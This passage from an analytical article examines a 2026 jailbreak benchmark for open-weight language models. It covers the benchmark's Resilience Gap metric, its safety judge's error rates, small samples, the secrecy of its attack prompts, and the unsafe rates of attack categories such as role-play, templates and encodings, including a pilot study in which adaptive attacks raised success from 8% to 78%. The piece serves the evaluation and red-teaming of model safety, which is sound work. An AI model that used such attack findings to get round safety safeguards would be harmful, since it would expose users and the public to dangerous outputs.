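| Average Resilience Gap (points) | 19.8 | 7.6 |
| Harmful answers judged safe (%) | 17.1 | 16.4 |
| Safe answers judged harmful (%) | 29.7 | 37.9 |

The models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed, so the smaller gap does not show that models improved. The three smaller models in v1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points.

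The judge's error rates do not fit the results either. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers, even a perfectly safe model would have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%, but the measured average under attack was 18.65%. The error rates come from a separate set of 859 labelled answers, which must differ considerably from those in the benchmark, so readers cannot use these rates to correct the scores.

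Some of the figures also come from very few answers. Without attacks, the unsafe rate for violent crimes was 1.56%, or three of the 192 answers that eight models gave to 24 prompts.

The gap can be a misleading measure of safety. A model that gives unsafe answers 30% of the time with or without attacks has a gap of zero, while a much safer model that goes from 2% to 10% has a gap of eight points. Maple and colleagues avoid this problem by grading models on their unsafe rate under attack. Three large models had negative gaps, so they seemed safer under attack. The models may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret the altered requests, or the judge may have missed harmful answers in an unusual form.

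### Secrecy or outside checking?

Maple and colleagues withhold the altered prompts and the identity of the attacks so that developers can't train on the prompts and attackers don't get a collection of working jailbreaks. The second risk matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can fix every copy. The unaltered prompts are less secret, since they come from AILuminate's practice set, which is partly public, with the rest available on request.

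Secrecy makes errors harder to find. After testing, Maple and colleagues discovered that one of the eight models had helped to generate the prompts for one attack, which could have made that model look weaker than it was. They disclosed this and calculated that its grade would not change, but readers could not have found the problem themselves. By contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* could test HarmBench's judge because that judge is public.

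Prompts are also hard to hide from a company that runs its own model, since it can record every query, as companies can on Chatbot Arena. This is one reason v1.0 covers only open-weight models and leaves out the proprietary models that many people use.

Users also can't see how each model does against each category of attack, which they would need to choose attacks for themselves. Maple and colleagues publish results by attack category only as averages over all eight models. Role-play and templates had the highest unsafe rate, 35.7%, while encodings and small changes to the text were among the categories with rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. They plan to publish results for each model once they can give proper margins of error.

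There are strong reasons to hide the current prompts, but they do not justify hiding how well the judge performs. MLCommons already offers auditors controlled access, and so far a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. Outside auditors could also relabel a random sample of answers for each model and attack, and publish the judge's error rates without revealing any prompts.

### What a 2026 leaderboard can claim

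A leaderboard can report how often, under the attacks tested, a particular version of a model gave answers that a particular judge labelled harmful. Large differences in this rate between models are informative. The hand-written template in JailbreakBench worked on 90% of behaviours with Vicuna and none with Llama-2, and judge errors of the size Chao and colleagues measured could not explain that gap.

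Small differences between scores are not reliable. In the 2026 MLCommons results, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a Resilience Gap of 3.3 points. At an unsafe rate near the 11% average, a score from 264 prompts has a sampling error of almost four points either way, before counting judge errors.

A good grade is also weak evidence that a model can resist skilled attackers. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert who adapted attacks to a specific model would get a substantially higher unsafe rate than AILuminate reports. In a pilot study they describe, automated adjustments raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The 2026 jailbreak benchmark still uses a fixed set of attacks, each with one prompt and one answer, so its grades do not cover attackers who adapt over a long conversation or models that can use tools.
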